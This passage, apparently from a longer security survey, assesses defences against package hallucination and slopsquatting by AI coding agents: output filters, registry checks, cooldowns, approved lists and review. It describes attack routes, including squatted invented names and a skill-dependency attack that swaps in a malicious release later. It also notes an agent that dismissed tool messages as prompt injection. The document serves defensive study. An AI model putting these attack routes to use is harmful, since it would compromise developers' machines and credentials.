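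*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the rate from 21.23% to 2.56% on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose average coding score rose slightly. On a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding score dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers trained each model on 20 requests and tested it on 40 rewordings of those requests, so the results don't show whether the improvement extends to unrelated tasks.

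*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from inventing package names in install commands. A model writes a name in fragments. After the model writes "pip install", PackMonitor blocks every next fragment that could not lead to a name on a given list, and the model can stop only when it has completed a listed name. With PyPI's contents as the list, the rate of invented names fell from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero on all five models tested. Answers took 7–28% longer. HumanEval scores did not change, which is unsurprising because the problems ask for short functions and PackMonitor only affects install commands.

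The tested version does not check names that a model writes into a dependency file, and Liu and colleagues did not try it with coding agents. Blocking an invented name forces the model to choose another name, which may belong to an unsuitable package. If the list is a copy of PyPI, it will include any squatted name after the next update. A shorter list of trusted packages would avoid this but would rule out many useful ones. Users of most commercial models could not add such a filter because it has to control the model's choice of each fragment.

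These methods address only package names. A security reminder in the prompt helped some recent models write considerably more secure code, as the LSCBench results showed.

### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

A developer or agent can check whether a package exists in the registry before installing it. This catches only names that nobody has claimed. Once an attacker registers a name that a model invented, the package passes the check.

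Raj and Sahu built a detector that first looks up each package name on PyPI and then examines the records of packages that exist. In 385 runs with two Llama models, it gave 179 warnings. Half concerned packages that someone had already registered, so a lookup alone would have missed these packages.

One of these was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The package for that job is tabula-py. Schipper (2026) points out in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence* that tabula is an unrelated text formatter last released in 2012. Nothing suggests that it is malicious, but a hostile package with the same name would also pass the lookup.

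A lookup can also raise false alarms. Schipper checked 34 package names that his agents had proposed in August 2026, and the only one missing from the registries was a tool he had written but never published.

The second step of Raj and Sahu's detector has weaknesses too. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link provided 82% of the information it used, and a simple rule based on those two did about as well as the trained detector. According to Raj and Sahu, the PyPI interface that the detector queries shows a package's maintainers only to administrators, and new projects often have sparse records, so legitimate packages can easily look suspicious. An attacker could also add a GitHub link, a tactic the researchers did not test.

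Other tools compare packages with a database of known malware. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) mentions two, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, which block a listed package when someone tries to install it. They can't block malware until somebody has discovered and reported it.

Package records might fill some of that gap. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a check of packages' age, releases, authors and descriptions that flagged two registered packages that were not in the OSV malware database. But the check put the chance of a problem at only about 30%, and the researchers did not establish that either package was malicious. They intended such a warning to prompt someone to look at the package, not to block it.

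### Approved lists and lockfiles

An approved list makes the package manager refuse any package that nobody in the organisation has accepted. A squatted package then needs a person's approval, however convincing its records look. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages more effective than an existence check, but call it blunt because someone has to keep it up to date. If approval takes days, developers may start approving packages without much thought. A list that names packages but not versions would also let through a hijacked release of an approved package such as axios.

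A lockfile fixes the version of each dependency. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack on agent skills that the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January. A skill includes a Python script that names a dependency without a version. When someone reviews the skill, the dependency is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script installs that version the next time it runs, although nobody has changed the skill. A lockfile would prevent the switch, but it would not help if the package was malicious when the developer first chose it.

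### Blocked install scripts

According to npm's documentation, npm 12 blocks install scripts except for packages that the project's settings allow to run them, and at the end of each installation it lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. The block also covers packages that have no install script of their own but that npm would otherwise compile automatically, according to GitHub.

Before this change, developers could tell npm to ignore all install scripts. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), hostile code could still run, because a dependency fetched from a Git repository could include a settings file that made npm run another program in place of Git. npm 12 prevents this by refusing Git dependencies by default.

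Blocking scripts mostly delays malicious code rather than removing it. The malware in the August 2026 npm campaign ran when a program loaded the package, and a coding agent often loads a new package within minutes to test its work.

### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, or cooldown, a package manager ignores releases younger than a certain age. It works best against hijacked packages, because registries often remove the malicious versions quickly, as they did in most of the attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents, including attacks on axios and three other well-known packages whose malicious versions disappeared within hours.

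Waiting periods have spread quickly. Simon Willison's summary of Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists seven package managers that added or improved the option between September 2025 and February 2026, including npm and Python's pip. pnpm 11 waits one day by default, though it accepts a newer release if no older one fits. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), its update tool Dependabot has waited three days by default since July. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, because waiting would leave a known flaw open for longer.

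The new defaults probably matter more than the option did. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 turned on its waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026, when it was off by default. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. Warnings from security tools led to 43 of the 75 adoptions that were purely for security.

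Waiting does much less against slopsquatting, because the attacker may register an invented name months before an agent asks for it, and the package could then be old enough to pass. A short wait also fails against patient attackers. The hostile code in event-stream was public for about seven weeks before npm removed it.

### Does waiting only work if someone else goes first?

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait before installing new releases rely on others to install them first and suffer the attacks. If everybody waited a week, it argues, people would discover attacks a week later.

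If every developer waited a day before installing new releases, far fewer people would be at risk, because many malicious releases can be discovered without a victim. Scanners examine new releases as soon as they appear, whether or not anyone has installed them. Socket's scanner, for example, flagged the malicious axios release within minutes.

The objection is stronger for attacks that scanners miss. A user's warning message exposed the event-stream attack, and a developer who noticed slow logins discovered the XZ backdoor. Somebody had to run the affected software first, so a universal delay could have postponed both discoveries. Waiting also protects only installations that follow the rule. According to the essay, a single install command run outside a project can bypass the project's settings.

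The essay's alternative is for the registry to hold new releases in a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine them before the public could install them. Debian already holds packages for 2–10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, and the registry could warn a maintainer about a release they had not made. But urgent repairs would need a faster route, which attackers would try to use. npm has taken a small step in this direction with optional staged releases, which a maintainer approves after a malware scan.

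### Reserving invented names

Registries can also stop attackers from registering the package names that models invent. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats some variant spellings as the same name. According to Schipper's figures, these rules blocked 68 of the 109 Python names on Churilov's earlier list of names that more than one model invented.

Reserving the most frequently invented package names could reduce the risk a lot for little effort, since the few names that all five models in Churilov's test invented made up a large share of the mentions. But the rest of the mentions were spread over more than 2,000 names, and new models will invent different ones, so a registry would have to identify and reserve new names regularly. It would also need a way to release a reserved name for a genuine project.

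### Checking the versions that agents choose

YUL, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, looks for outdated versions as well as nonexistent packages. When an agent tries to write a dependency file or run an install command with a specific version, YUL looks up the newest release. If the agent's choice is older or doesn't exist, YUL blocks the action and tells the agent what to change. The defence that Bagmar and Saraf built for Claude Code also blocks bad install commands, but it doesn't check dependency files and accepts old versions that have no known vulnerability.

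Sharma and colleagues ran two agents three times on each of 60 tasks and looked at the runs in which the agent added the expected dependency. Without YUL, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). Many of these outdated dependencies were reusable steps for GitHub Actions pipelines, for which both agents wrote an outdated version every time. Without those steps, the rates were 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

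With YUL, agents running Opus corrected 39 of 42 outdated choices, and those running DeepSeek corrected 52 of 54. In its two failures, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a suspected prompt injection and ignored it, because the newer version numbers had not appeared in its training data. Opus did not reject the messages, apparently because Claude Code instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user.

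The results show that YUL makes agents use newer versions, but not how many vulnerabilities this removes, since an outdated version may have none. By design, YUL also accepts a squatted package once someone registers its name. Directing agents to the newest release also conflicts with waiting periods. YUL would have directed agents to the malicious axios release during the three hours it was available. A better rule would select the newest release that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for security fixes.

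### At review

A static analyser can check every change for known flaws. Its main limits are missed flaws and false alarms. CodeQL missed most of CodeBreaker's disguised samples, and Kordonsky and colleagues found that roughly a fifth of the scanner warnings they checked by hand were wrong.

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when attacks are rare. Bagmar and Saraf's name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, or 0.5%. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 packages, one of which is malicious, and a checker with the same error rate catches it. The reviewers would receive about 50 false alarms along with the real one:

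9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50.

If investigating each warning took 20 minutes, reviewers would spend about 17 hours to find one attack. That might be worthwhile, but reviewers who have just dismissed 30 false alarms may not look carefully at the next warning.

Human reviewers can check whether the project needs the package at all, which scanners usually don't do. They can also notice when the code lacks a rule that the request never stated, such as which files users may open. But agents now draft a large share of pull requests, and Haynes' estimate of review costs suggests that reading all of them closely is expensive.

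A second model could do some of this checking. Bagmar and Saraf found that even a model that had installed a bad package could recognise the problem when a user asked for a review. But a reviewer from the same model family may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. When Raj and Sahu's smaller Llama model kept producing suspect names, they passed the request to a larger Llama model, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu recommend using a second model from another family, but they did not test one.

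AI reviewers can also raise false alarms. The AI-invented vulnerabilities that reached official records show how convincing a false report can look. A report is much easier to trust if it includes an attack that works on the flawed code and fails on the repaired version, as LSCBench required of its tests. Poisoned models are harder to check for this way because a tester may never use the trigger.

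### One unfamiliar package

Suppose an agent working on the photo tool needs to read the location stored in a picture, and proposes an npm package the developer has never heard of. The model invented the name, but an attacker registered it three months ago. The package works as described and has a public repository and several releases. It also steals passwords whenever a program loads it, and nobody has reported it yet.

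| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the model's output, using all registered names | Passes | The name is on the list |
| Registry lookup | Passes | The package exists |
| Malware database | Passes | Nobody has reported the package |
| Package records | Probably passes | It has several releases and a repository |
| YUL | Passes | The agent chose the newest version |
| Seven-day waiting period | Passes | An older release is available |
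| Blocked install scripts | Passes | The hostile code runs later |
| Lockfile | Passes | It records the agent's choice |
| Approved list | Stops it | Nobody has approved the package |
| Scan of the package's code | May stop it | The scanner has to recognise the theft |
| Review of the pull request | May stop it | The reviewer has to question the package |

Without an approved list or a scan before installation, the package would probably reach the developer's machine. The agent would then start the photo tool to test its work, and the hostile code would run with the developer's permissions. A colleague who rejected the pull request the next morning would protect the tool's users, but the attacker would already have the developer's passwords.

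With an approved list, the agent has to ask the developer before installing any package that isn't on it. The developer can then find out who publishes the package, whether an established project recommends it, and whether a few lines of code would do the same job. The list doesn't help if the developer approves the package after only a glance at its tidy documentation.

Some of these results would be different if the agent had chosen the malicious axios release an hour after it appeared. An approved list containing axios would have let the release through. A one-day waiting period would have stopped it, and so would blocking install scripts, because the trojan depended on one.
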